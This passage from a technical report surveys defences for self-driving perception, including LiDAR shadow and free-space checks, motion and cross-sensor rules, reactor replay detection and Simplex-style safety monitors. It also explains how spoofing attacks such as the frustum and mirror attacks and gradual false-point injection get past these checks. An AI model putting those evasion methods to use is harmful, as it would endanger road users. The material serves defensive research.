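For a LiDAR 2 metres above the road and a car 1.5 metres high whose far end is 8 metres away, *l* is 8 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 24 metres. The LiDAR should receive no points from the road surface between 8 and 32 metres in that direction. If it receives any, beams must have passed through the supposed car.

Real shadows contain some stray points, so Shadow-Catcher gives each point a weight and raises an alarm only if the total score is too high. Points near the object and near the middle of the shadow get the most weight. Hau and colleagues checked 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found shadows for 597 of 607 objects. In tests, Shadow-Catcher flagged 94% of false objects placed five to eight metres ahead.

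The shadow-based method is limited to about 10 metres and 200 false points. Each false point replaces the true one further along the same beam, so an attacker with enough points can remove the road points behind the false object and create a realistic shadow. At greater distances the LiDAR receives fewer points from the road, so 200 false points can be enough to do this.

The frustum attack also gets past Shadow-Catcher, because the false car is placed in the real car's shadow, which is already empty of lidar points. When Hallyburton and colleagues ran Shadow-Catcher with four fusion systems, between 58% and just over 90% of the attacks that had succeeded without it still succeeded.

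Shadows can also reveal an object that an attacker has hidden. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) describes software that searches for empty regions and works back to whatever caused them. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this search takes tens of seconds per scene on average, which is far too long for a moving car.

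An attacker can fake a LiDAR shadow without a laser. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues used materials that LiDAR measures poorly to create empty patches, which made detectors report objects that were not there. A rule that checks for an empty patch behind each object might accept these false objects too.

### Possible speeds and accelerations

A motion rule compares an object's positions in successive frames. Suppose the software places a car at 100, 101.5 and 105 metres along the road in three frames, 0.1 seconds apart. Its speed would have risen from 15 to 35 metres per second, an acceleration of 200 metres per second squared. Ordinary cars accelerate or brake at no more than about 10 metres per second squared, so the last detection cannot belong to the same car.

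Measurement noise makes a strict limit impractical. If each position can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the calculated acceleration can be wrong by (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 0.1² = 40 metres per second squared, and a limit of 10 would reject many real cars. Trackers therefore predict the next position and allow for uncertainty:

*q* = *z*ᵀ*Q*⁻¹*z*

Here *z* is the difference between the predicted and measured positions, and *Q* describes how large such differences normally are. For a single coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a difference of 1 metre gives *q* = (1/0.5)² = 4. A limit of 6.63 accepts 99% of genuine measurements, so the tracker accepts this measurement. A difference of 2 metres gives *q* = 16, so the tracker ignores the measurement.

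Such a rule stops a false object from jumping, but an attacker can move it gradually. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated ten clusters of 65 false points over two seconds, placed so that a stationary car at a junction seemed to accelerate towards the victim. The detector detected eight of the ten clusters, and all eight passed a 99% limit of this kind. The tracker then predicted a collision in just over a second. In a motorway scene, five clusters over one second made a car ahead appear to pull away although it was actually keeping pace, which could cause adaptive cruise control to speed up and close the gap.

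### Agreement between sensors

A cross-sensor rule accepts an object only if another kind of sensor confirms it, much as missile-warning operators look for confirmation of a launch from a second type of sensor. For a camera and a LiDAR, the rule usually checks whether their boxes overlap in the image. The frustum attack is designed to pass this test. A stricter rule would also check the object's distance.

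An object of height *h* at distance *d* appears *Fh/d* pixels tall, where *F* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *F* = 1,000, a car 1.5 metres high and 25 metres away is 60 pixels tall. If false LiDAR points make the car appear to be 32 metres away, its implied height is 60 × 32 / 1,000 = 1.92 metres. That is reasonable for a large car, so a rule that checks height cannot reject it. An apparent distance of 50 metres would imply a height of 3 metres, which the rule could reject. The rule limits how far an attacker can shift the car's apparent position, but it does not prevent the attack. A radar would help more, because it measures the distance directly.

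If a rule requires sensors to agree, one sensor's failure can also remove a real object. If a camera misses 10% of pedestrians at night, a LiDAR misses 5%, and the errors are independent, a rule that needs both sensors misses 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5% of pedestrians. A rule that accepts a detection from either sensor misses only 0.5%, but an attacker then needs to fool only one of them to create a false pedestrian.

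*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) points out that defences often treat mismatches between sensors as rare and therefore suspicious, although poor light and blocked views regularly cause harmless ones. A LiDAR object with no match in the image could be a fake or a real object that the camera missed. The paper presents a mirror attack that exploits this ambiguity.

### Motion that matches the commands

A control-consistency rule compares a vehicle's reported motion with the commands its computer has just sent. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second receives a command to brake at 4 metres per second squared and steer straight ahead. After half a second it should have travelled 20 × 0.5 − ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 9.5 metres. If the satellite-navigation receiver reports 14 metres, or a one-metre sideways shift, the reported position is probably wrong. The rule needs some tolerance because a car brakes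 less well on a wet road or downhill.

*D-SLAMSpoof* presents an attack on LiDAR positioning and a defence, ISD-SLAM. The defence uses measured motion instead of commands, relying on dead reckoning, which estimates the vehicle's movement from its inertial sensors. In the paper's tests, it detected the spoofing accurately and reduced the resulting position error.

Dead reckoning drifts, so the software must regularly correct it with a position from an outside source, which may be the one under attack. If a rule allows the two positions to differ by up to 0.5 metres each second and then restarts dead reckoning from the accepted position, an attacker who adds 0.4 metres of error a second can shift the car's calculated position by 2 metres in five seconds.

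### Replayed reactor signals

Replay attacks also threaten nuclear reactors, where an intruder could feed recorded sensor readings to the control system. A standard failure detector raises an alarm when readings differ from the expected values by more than normal noise. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, cite a proof that, for a standard linear plant model, this detector's performance during a replay approaches its performance without one. If the plant was running steadily during the recording and is still running the same way, the replayed readings contain only normal noise around the expected values.

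Physics links a reactor's signals to one another. If operators withdraw a control rod, the neutron count should rise, so a level count replayed by an attacker would contradict the rod's position. Dahm and colleagues combined rules about such correlations with a learned model for PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University. Neural networks trained only on normal operation predict the reactor's behaviour from eight signals, and the software flags unusually large prediction errors. It then calculates how much each signal contributed to the error, and the rules help separate falsified data from ordinary anomalies. On data from the reactor, the system detected false data with more than 93% accuracy and less than 1% false positives. These figures are for the combined system, so they don't show how well the rules would work alone.

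If an intruder replays recordings of every signal from the same period, the signals remain consistent with one another. To detect the replay, engineers can add a small random variation, called a watermark, to the plant's commands. Live sensor readings should show its effect, but an old recording cannot, because the controller chose the variation after the recording was made. The watermark makes control slightly less precise.

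### When the attacker knows the rule

Let *A* be the set of measurements an attacker can produce, *P* the set that the rule accepts, and *H* the set that would lead to a harmful action. The rule holds against an attacker who knows it if no measurement belongs to all three:

*A* ∩ *P* ∩ *H* = ∅

CARLO came close to this in 2020 for false cars just ahead, because 200 points cannot block 2,000 beams. Its designers also tried an adaptive attack, which looked for a position where the detector would draw a smaller box with less free space inside. The attack failed, but it could only move and rotate the false points as a group. The designers acknowledged that about 1,500 well-placed points would make a false car indistinguishable from a real one. According to Zhang, Panse and colleagues, PLA-LiDAR, the 2023 attack mentioned earlier, injected up to 4,200. The frustum attack does not need hardware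 that can inject so many points, because it uses positions where the rule already accepts cars with few points.

Attackers can also exploit a rule to remove detections of real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues placed false points behind real cars so that beams would appear to CARLO to have passed through them. The attack works best at long range, where cars return fewer points. According to Hau and colleagues, a KITTI car 5 to 10 metres away returns 2,040 points on average, so moving 200 of them behind the car gives a *g* of about 0.1. A car 45 to 50 metres away returns 36, and moving 30 of those gives 0.83. In simulation, the attack made CARLO reject more than 40% of real cars at 50 metres.

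*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) tested an informed attacker in more detail. The attacker stands a flat mirror at the roadside so that it reflects the LiDAR's beams onto a real car, which can be the victim's own. The LiDAR calculates positions as if each pulse travelled in a straight line, so it places a phantom car behind the mirror. The study found that CARLO missed all 191 phantoms in real recordings. Every false point comes from a real echo of the LiDAR's own pulse, and a reflected car can return about as many points as a real car seen through a window the size of the mirror.

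The MirrorGuard filter looks for large flat surfaces and tests whether an object behind one could be a reflection. Every beam that forms such a phantom must have hit the mirror, and because the mirror is opaque, the LiDAR cannot directly detect anything behind it. The phantom is also dim, because the light reflects off the mirror on the way out and again on the way back. A mirror that reflects 40% of the light each time passes on only 0.4² = 16%.

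In nine recordings of real attacks, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantoms' points and wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million others. In simulation, a car running Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 attack runs without MirrorGuard and in none of the 20 runs with it.

Bouferroum and colleagues compared MirrorGuard with five learned detectors. The table shows the average percentage of phantom points removed by MirrorGuard and the two best of these:

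| Method | Mirror angle included in training | Mirror angle left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| LMNet (learned) | 98.4 | 50.0 |
| SalsaNext (learned) | 88.8 | 60.9 |
| MirrorGuard (no training) | 96.3 | 96.6 |

LMNet was slightly better on familiar angles but lost half the phantom's points on new ones. MirrorGuard did not have this problem because the physics of reflection is the same at every angle.

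An attacker who knows about the darkness test could look for a brighter object to reflect. The researchers tested this by editing recorded data instead of building brighter phantoms. When they roughly doubled the phantom's brightness, MirrorGuard still removed 89% of its points. With the darkness test switched off, it removed 89% even when the phantom was 100 times brighter, because the attacker cannot make the mirror transparent. The researchers did not consider curved or moving mirrors.

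### Real objects that fail the test

If software discards every detection that breaks a rule, the car will miss any real object that is wrongly flagged. In Hau and colleagues' tests, Shadow-Catcher flagged 6.9% of real objects, mainly because larger objects stood behind them and returned points from inside the expected shadow. Crowded streets contain many such arrangements. With ten real objects in view and independent errors, the chance of flagging at least one in a given frame would be 1 − 0.931¹⁰, or 51%. Hau and colleagues consider these errors less serious because the filter will still accept the larger object behind. But detecting a parked van does little to protect a pedestrian standing in front of it if the car plans to drive past the van.

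When Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt Shadow-Catcher, their version wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of real objects across four fusion systems, far more than in the original test. One reason is that the original test used hand-labelled boxes, while theirs used less accurate boxes from a detector. Their version may also have been worse, because they had no access to the original code. But a car on the road has no hand-labelled boxes, so the original figure of 6.9% is probably too optimistic.

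There is much less evidence on rain and dust. CARLO and Shadow-Catcher were tested on KITTI, a fairly small dataset from one part of Germany, and Bouferroum and colleagues excluded weather from their study. The likely effect depends on the rule. Dust in front of a real car stops some beams early, but CARLO checks for beams that pass through the box, so dust alone should not make it reject the car. A wet road reflects much of the laser light away from the sensor and can leave gaps in the measured surface. Shadow-Catcher typically missed fake objects where the LiDAR had failed to measure the ground, so rain may make them harder to detect.

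Cross-sensor rules are more likely to reject real objects in bad weather. In glare, fog or dust, the conditions in the Tesla crashes described earlier, a rule that requires the camera to confirm every LiDAR detection could discard a pedestrian whom the LiDAR measured correctly.

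## Handing control to a simple verified system

Designers can apply fixed rules to the car's actions as well as to its detections. The learned software drives as long as its commands are safe, and a simple system takes over when they are not. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered.

A Simplex system has two controllers and a safety monitor that switches between them. The main controller is capable but unverified, and may be a neural network. The fallback does much less but is simple enough to verify. Engineers first used the architecture to test complex new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

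Only the monitor and the fallback need formal verification. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that developers can therefore update the main controller, or make it more complex, without repeating the verification. They add that even with runtime assurance, the main controller should be reasonably safe on its own.

### Acting before a crash is certain

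A monitor has to act before the vehicle breaks a rule. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within a safe set, which contains only the states from which the fallback can still prevent a crash.

For a car at distance *d* from a wall, with speed *v* towards it and maximum braking *a*, the safe set is

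*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall, moving at 18 metres per second, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 18²/12 = 27 metres to stop. The main controller proposes holding this speed for the next tenth of a second, which would leave the car 28.2 metres from the wall. That is enough room to stop, so the monitor allows it. The main controller then proposes the same again, which would leave only 26.4 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes. The car stops 1.2 metres from the wall.

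### Strange inputs and unsafe actions

In this example, the monitor did not need to identify why the main controller failed to brake. A sticker may have fooled the classifier, the software may have had a bug, or an intruder may have taken over the main computer. All three would lead to the same command, which the monitor would reject for the same reason.

A monitor that checks the car's actions lets it follow the harmless lorry with a turbine blade as long as the car keeps its distance, whereas one that switches to the fallback when the input looks strange would raise an alarm.

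Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checking actions is enough, even if the software that plans the fallback manoeuvre is also faulty. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. A backup planner adds further commands to it, ending with one that the vehicle can safely repeat forever, such as standing still.
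3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If every resulting state is safe, it stores the sequence. Otherwise it keeps what remains of the last sequence it stored.
4. The vehicle carries out the first command of the stored sequence.

The proof is by induction. The vehicle starts with a stored safe sequence. At each step, the monitor either replaces it with another safe sequence or continues with the old one, which is safe to the end. The vehicle therefore stays safe whatever the main controller and the planner produce. If the monitor runs out of time, it rejects the new sequence.

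A monitor that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the monitor never intervenes if every command from the main controller leaves a safe way to continue and the planner and monitor always find it. In one simulation, neural networks flew 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks had direct control, but with the monitor, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

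These proofs assume that the monitor has an accurate model of how the vehicle moves and correct information about the vehicle's state. They also cover only the harm that the rule describes. If a sticker hides a stop sign at an empty junction, a distance rule will not stop a car from driving through, because the car does not come too close to anything. A check for strange inputs might catch the sticker. Nesti and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use both kinds of check, although their own monitor used only the machine's physical state.

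### Returning to normal control

If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the main controller may immediately repeat its mistake. The system can then switch rapidly between the main controller and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out the machinery and make the ride unpleasant. The usual remedy is to keep the fallback in control until the vehicle meets a separate, stricter condition.

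Nesti and colleagues demonstrated this with a neural network that keeps a pendulum upright. From the pendulum's angles and speeds, their monitor calculates an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should be able to recover. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control only when the index falls below 0.1. When the researchers gave the pendulum a hard push, the fallback steadied it and the network then resumed control.

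They also built a small rover that used LiDAR and a neural network to drive along a corridor. The monitor lowered the speed limit as the rover approached an obstacle and stopped it at the shortest distance. After such a stop, a person had to approve before the network could drive again. In one test, the researchers played an intruder who doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a full stop. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. These demonstrations provide little evidence of how often the monitor would fail.

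The black-box version checks each command separately and accepts the main controller's next safe one without waiting, even if it has just rejected another. This interrupts the journey less, but it depends entirely on the check being right every time.

### Finding obstacles without a classifier

In the wall example, the monitor had the wall's position. On a road, it needs its own way of finding obstacles, because it cannot rely on the classifier it checks.

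*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reduces the task to detecting which parts of the road are blocked, since a car can avoid a collision without knowing what is blocking them. The changing labels that disrupted the software in the Tempe crash would not matter to such a system. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle does not make a collision more likely, but overestimating it does, so the researchers set a strict limit on overestimates.

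They then analysed Depth Clustering, an existing LiDAR algorithm with no learned parts. A LiDAR sends out beams at a series of vertical angles. For each horizontal direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the road. It calculates the slope of the line from each measured point to the next one up. The slope is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on the back of a van. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one step to the next, the algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle.

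When two neighbouring beams hit the upright face of an obstacle on a flat road, the slope between successive points is 0° on the road, some angle α from the last road point to the first obstacle point, and 90° between the two obstacle points. The slope changes by α and then by 90° − α. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold, and the algorithm cannot miss the obstacle. If only one beam hits it, detection depends on whether α is greater than 10°.

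The gap between neighbouring beams widens in proportion to distance, so an obstacle must be taller to be sure of catching two of them further away. Bansal and colleagues calculated the exact limit for both cases and drew a straight line above it. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* when

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the LiDAR, its height above the road and the algorithm's threshold. The analysis also covers sloping surfaces, objects with a gap underneath, changes in the road's gradient and small errors in measured distance. Nobody has an equivalent formula for a neural network that detects vehicles.

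### From detection to a safe speed

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this guarantee to calculate how fast a car may drive. Suppose a regulation sets the height *h* of the smallest obstacle that every car must detect. Solving the formula for distance gives *D* = (*h* − *b*)/*k*, the greatest distance at which detection is certain. *D* also cannot exceed the LiDAR's range, and the designer can subtract a safety margin.

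The car travels *vL* during a delay of *L* seconds and *v*²/2*a* while braking. It stops in time if

*vL* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *D*

Multiplying by 2*a* gives *v*² + 2*aLv* − 2*aD* ≤ 0, and solving this for *v* gives the highest safe speed:

*v*ₘₐₓ = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a 0.5-second delay covers 7.5 metres before it starts braking and 18.75 metres while braking. The LiDAR must therefore detect the obstacle from at least about 26 metres away for the car to stop in time.

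A simple rule estimates the height this guarantees. The lowest beam to clear the road in front of an obstacle hits it at most one gap above the ground, and the next beam hits it at most two gaps up. Two beams therefore always hit an obstacle at least two gaps high, so *b* is zero and *k* is twice the angle between beams, in radians. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this cautious rule for air taxis.

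The table applies it to two illustrative LiDARs with evenly spaced beams. One has 64 beams across 20°, like the main LiDAR in the Waymo dataset, so *k* is about 0.011. The other has 32 beams across 41°, like the one in the *Perception Simplex* simulations, so *k* is about 0.047.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Height guaranteed, 64 beams | Height guaranteed, 32 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 13 m | 0.15 m | 0.62 m |
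| 15 m/s | 26 m | 0.29 m | 1.22 m |
| 20 m/s | 43 m | 0.48 m | 2.02 m |
| 25 m/s | 65 m | 0.72 m | 3.01 m |

At 15 metres per second, a car with the finer LiDAR is certain to detect anything at least 29 centimetres high in time to stop. With the coarser one, the guarantee covers only objects at least 1.22 metres high, which excludes a small child. The algorithm may still detect the child, but nobody has proved that it will.

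The exact limits are less conservative than this rule. For the real Waymo LiDAR, Bansal and colleagues found that the minimum height for guaranteed detection stayed below half a metre out to 75 metres. For the simulated LiDAR, their figures imply that obstacles 0.75 metres high are guaranteed to be detected at about 21 metres, where the simple rule would require a height of almost a metre.

Bad weather shortens *D*. Using typical values for how strongly air absorbs and scatters laser light, the researchers estimate that haze reduces a LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With the same brakes and delay, cutting the range from 75 metres to 7.5 lowers the allowed speed from 27 metres per second to 7. In dense fog the range would be 0.75 metres, but the Waymo LiDAR's lowest beam reaches the road 6.7 metres away, so the guarantee would disappear.

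The safe speed also depends on *a*, the maximum deceleration. A designer who has to assume the worst brakes and the wettest road must set a low speed limit for every journey. A car that can detect an obstacle at 26 metres, with a delay of half a second, may drive at 12.6 metres per second if it assumes braking of 4 metres per second squared. If it has just confirmed that it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it may drive at 16.8 metres per second. Bansal, Zhao and colleagues propose estimating maximum deceleration continuously during flight for their air taxi, whose fallback is to stop and hover. The safety proof then also relies on that estimate being right.

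### Perception Simplex in operation

Perception Simplex runs the geometric algorithm alongside complete self-driving software. For each obstacle that the algorithm finds, the safety layer checks whether a detection from the learned detector covers it. If none does, the safety layer works out everywhere the obstacle could be during the time the car needs to stop, and brakes if the car's planned path crosses that area.

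The geometric algorithm should work well against an adversarial input that hides an object, because it does not use categories. A neural network may be unable to categorise a painted car or a 3D-printed shape, but the object still stands up from the road. Bansal and colleagues simulated the result of such an attack by deleting detections, rather than testing an actual attack. They also excluded LiDAR spoofing and objects with extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.

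The safety layer does not protect against triggering attacks. It can add braking but never cancels it, so a car whose classifier mistakes a projected image of a pedestrian for a real one will still brake. It also does not correct bad decisions about obstacles that the learned detector has found. In the researchers' example, a deer jumps in front of the car, and the main software detects it and decides to hit it rather than swerve into traffic. The safety layer does not intervene, because it cannot determine which collision is worse.

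The researchers checked the geometric algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset, which contained 98,224 labelled obstacles. Of these, 7,565 were far enough away for the algorithm to apply and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 as detected and flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the real object. The other ten were views of a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. The researchers concluded that the algorithm had missed none of the 7,565 obstacles.

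That is a good result, though it depends partly on the judgement of the method's developers. Finding no misses among 7,565 independent obstacles would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.04%. Many of the obstacles were views of the same object in successive frames, so this test provides weaker evidence than that.

The researchers ran 2,400 simulated trials in three configurations. In each trial, a car travelling at 5 to 40 metres per second started 10 to 100 metres behind a stationary vehicle. In the first configuration, the self-driving software Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, which showed the best possible outcome. In the third, Perception Simplex was active and the researchers deleted Apollo's detection of the stationary vehicle.

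With braking at 7.5 metres per second squared and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, the calculated safe speed was 17.7 metres per second. Below that speed, Perception Simplex did exactly as well as braking from the start. The car could still crash, because a car that starts 10 metres from the obstacle at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop. Above the safe speed, it had more collisions than the minimum possible.

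The limit of 17.7 is slightly optimistic because it assumes a delay of 10 milliseconds. In the slowest cases, the safety layer took 38 milliseconds to detect obstacles and another 10 to compare them. This 48-millisecond delay lowers the limit to 17.4, and adding 100 milliseconds for the next LiDAR scan lowers it to 16.7. The safety layer is still much faster than the software it checks, detecting obstacles in 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for Apollo's detector.

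### The cost of needless stops

A safety layer that brakes for every possible danger also brakes unnecessarily. In one simulation with no deleted detections and the obstacle in the next lane, the car braked slightly more than with Apollo alone. The extra braking occurred partly because the geometric algorithm briefly detected objects that were not there, and partly because it detected the obstacle before Apollo did.

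The problem is worse when the learned detector misses an object beside the vehicle's lane. The safety layer has no lane information, so it may stop for a parked car that the vehicle would have passed safely. Lane information would help, but it comes from learned software, and certification standards normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified results.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, propose an exception that lets the safety layer use a learned output if that output is independent of the function the layer guards. Their safety layer brakes fully for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

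### Which learned outputs the safety layer may use

The researchers describe the driving software as a graph. Each function is a point, and an arrow from one function to another means an error in the first can spread to the second. The graph contains no loops, and every path ends at the car's final action. Two functions are independent if no path leads from either to the other. Lane detection and obstacle detection are independent because neither uses the other's result.

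Let *B* = 1 mean that lane detection is wrong, *M* = 1 that the learned obstacle detector is wrong, and *A* = 1 that the car's action is unsafe as a result. The theorem is

P(*A* = 1 | *B* = 0, *M* = 1) = 0

If lane detection is right, the safety layer receives no false information and still catches any dangerous miss by the obstacle detector. Adding lane information does not weaken the original guarantee, which covered only errors in obstacle detection.

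When both functions fail, neither system offers a guarantee, but the risks differ. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error alone makes the car's action unsafe, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so if nothing catches it, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane error also misleads the safety layer. The table shows the probability of an unsafe action, with an example in which *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.5 and *f*₃ = 0.4:

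| System | Both functions wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 60% |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 36% |

The safety layer may not use an upstream function, meaning one whose output the learned obstacle detector also relies on. Suppose a learned filter removes noise from the LiDAR data before they reach the obstacle detector. If the safety layer also used the filtered data, a filter that mistakenly deleted a pedestrian could make both fail. In Perception Simplex, the safety layer does not use the filter, so the probability of an unsafe action from these two errors is zero. With a shared filter, that probability is the chance that the filter's error spreads to the safety layer multiplied by the chance that the missed pedestrian leads to an unsafe action. If those chances are 0.4 and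 0.5, the probability is 0.2.

The researchers also exclude downstream functions, which use the obstacle detector's output. Feeding these functions' results back to the safety layer would create a loop, which the proof does not cover.

The two errors can be related in practice even though they are independent in the graph. If lane detection and obstacle detection each failed by accident in one frame in a thousand, independently of each other, both would fail in one frame in a million. But an attacker could cause both errors together by hiding an obstacle from the detector and altering the road markings so that the obstacle seems to stand in the next lane. The safety layer would then release the accelerator when it should brake, whereas Perception Simplex, which ignores lanes, would brake.

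A shared earlier stage could cause the same double failure without an attacker. The researchers' main test used TransFuser++, a single end-to-end network that processes camera and LiDAR data and outputs both lanes and obstacles. If both outputs depend on the same early features, an error there can reach the safety layer through the lane information, which is an indirect form of the forbidden upstream case. The theorem still holds because it assumes correct lane detection, but the safety guarantee depends on that assumption more than the word "independent" suggests.

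### Results for Synergistic Simplex

The researchers tested the exception in CARLA, running each system ten times in each of two scenarios. To simulate the network missing an obstacle, they recorded its driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| System | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
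|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex prevented every collision with an obstacle in the car's lane, but stopped needlessly in nine out of ten runs when the obstacle was beside the lane. Adding lane information removed most of those stops. Completed routes still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned software alone. Ten runs are too few to measure these rates precisely, and the tests included no other traffic.

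When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car never completed the route with either safety system, because it braked to a halt, which ended the run. Synergistic Simplex has a second connection that could help, through which the safety layer sends the missed obstacle's position to the main software and requests a new plan before braking. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. TransFuser++ cannot accept such requests, so the researchers tested this part separately in another simulator, nuPlan. The car got past the obstacle and completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner happened to begin changing lanes early enough, so the benefit depends heavily on the planner. Nobody has yet tested both connections in one system.

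### What the guarantee assumes

Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex share four main assumptions:

- **The sensors work.** Every LiDAR beam that hits something solid within range must return a true distance, and the data must arrive on time. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which for the Waymo LiDAR means 17 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of it.
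- **Obstacles stand still.** The guarantee also holds for objects that move away from the car, so it covers much motorway driving. It does not cover oncoming or crossing traffic. A car that stops from 15 metres per second under the conditions above takes three seconds, during which an oncoming car at the same speed covers 45 metres. The LiDAR would have to detect it at 71 metres instead of 26.
- **Only the existence of an object matters.** The safety layer does not know what an object is, and it does not read signs or traffic lights. A red light that the classifier misses is outside the guarantee.
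- **Braking is the only emergency action.** The brakes must deliver the assumed deceleration. The safety layer cannot steer around an obstacle and does not check whether the vehicle behind can stop.

Synergistic Simplex also needs correct lane detection.

The proof for the geometric algorithm is also incomplete. It covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that group points into objects and filter out noise. Those later steps reduce needless braking, but an error in one of them could in principle discard a real obstacle that the proven step had found. The Waymo test included the whole algorithm and found no such case, so the evidence for these steps is experimental, as it is for a neural network.

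## Rule-based checks in cars, aircraft and missile warning

Perception Simplex is a research system whose developers have published its assumptions in detail. Companies and armed forces that build rule-based checks into working machines disclose much less. They often leave unclear where a check gets its information and whether the rest of the system can overrule it.

### NVIDIA's two driving systems

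The chip company NVIDIA supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In its announcement, NVIDIA describes two complete sets of software, or "stacks". An end-to-end network does the core driving, while a "classical" stack runs in parallel and adds redundancy and safety limits.

NVIDIA has described how the two stacks interact in several ways. In a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang said a "policy and safety evaluator" lets the network drive when it is confident and otherwise returns control to the classical stack. A diagram in NVIDIA's safety brief (2025) shows the car following either a "validated" plan from the network or a fallback plan. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a weaker, second-hand source, reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually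 the network's.

These designs could respond very differently to an attack. If a roadside poster caused the network to classify the road as clear while a pedestrian was crossing, an evaluator that relies on the network's confidence would leave the network in control. An evaluator that compares the network's plan with obstacles found by the classical stack would reject the plan if the classical stack had detected the pedestrian. If the car weighs safety against comfort, the result would depend on the weights.

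NVIDIA's documents do not specify how the evaluator measures confidence or which stack prevails when only one detects an obstacle. Ali Kani, who heads its automotive business, mentions redundancy in sensing, planning and execution but no order of precedence (Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*). The company's more recent *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers only to "independent safety checks". In June 2026, NVIDIA listed automatic emergency braking among its "deterministic, rule-based functions". Emergency braking can presumably override both stacks, but NVIDIA does not explain this.

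It is also unclear how independent the stacks are. The "classical" stack may use neural networks too, since the older, modular approach used several for perception, according to NVIDIA's safety report. If both stacks run learned detectors on the same camera images, one patch might fool both. The car cannot run a geometric check like the one in Perception Simplex because it has no LiDAR. Its 27 sensors are cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors, according to Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*.

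The two stacks may share a chip. Mercedes-Benz says the computer performs 254 trillion operations a second, which matches the figure for a single Orin processor in NVIDIA's safety report, although Huang spoke of two processors.

For now, the driver is the final fallback, because the CLA's function is a Level 2 system that a person must supervise at all times. Mercedes-Benz plans to launch it in the US and Germany in the first half of 2027. Chinese customers already have a version that Mercedes-Benz developed with a different partner, Momenta. The order of precedence will matter more at Level 4, where the car needs no driver within the conditions it was designed for. Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA named Level 4 as an aim when they extended their partnership in October 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*).

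### Waymo's validation layer

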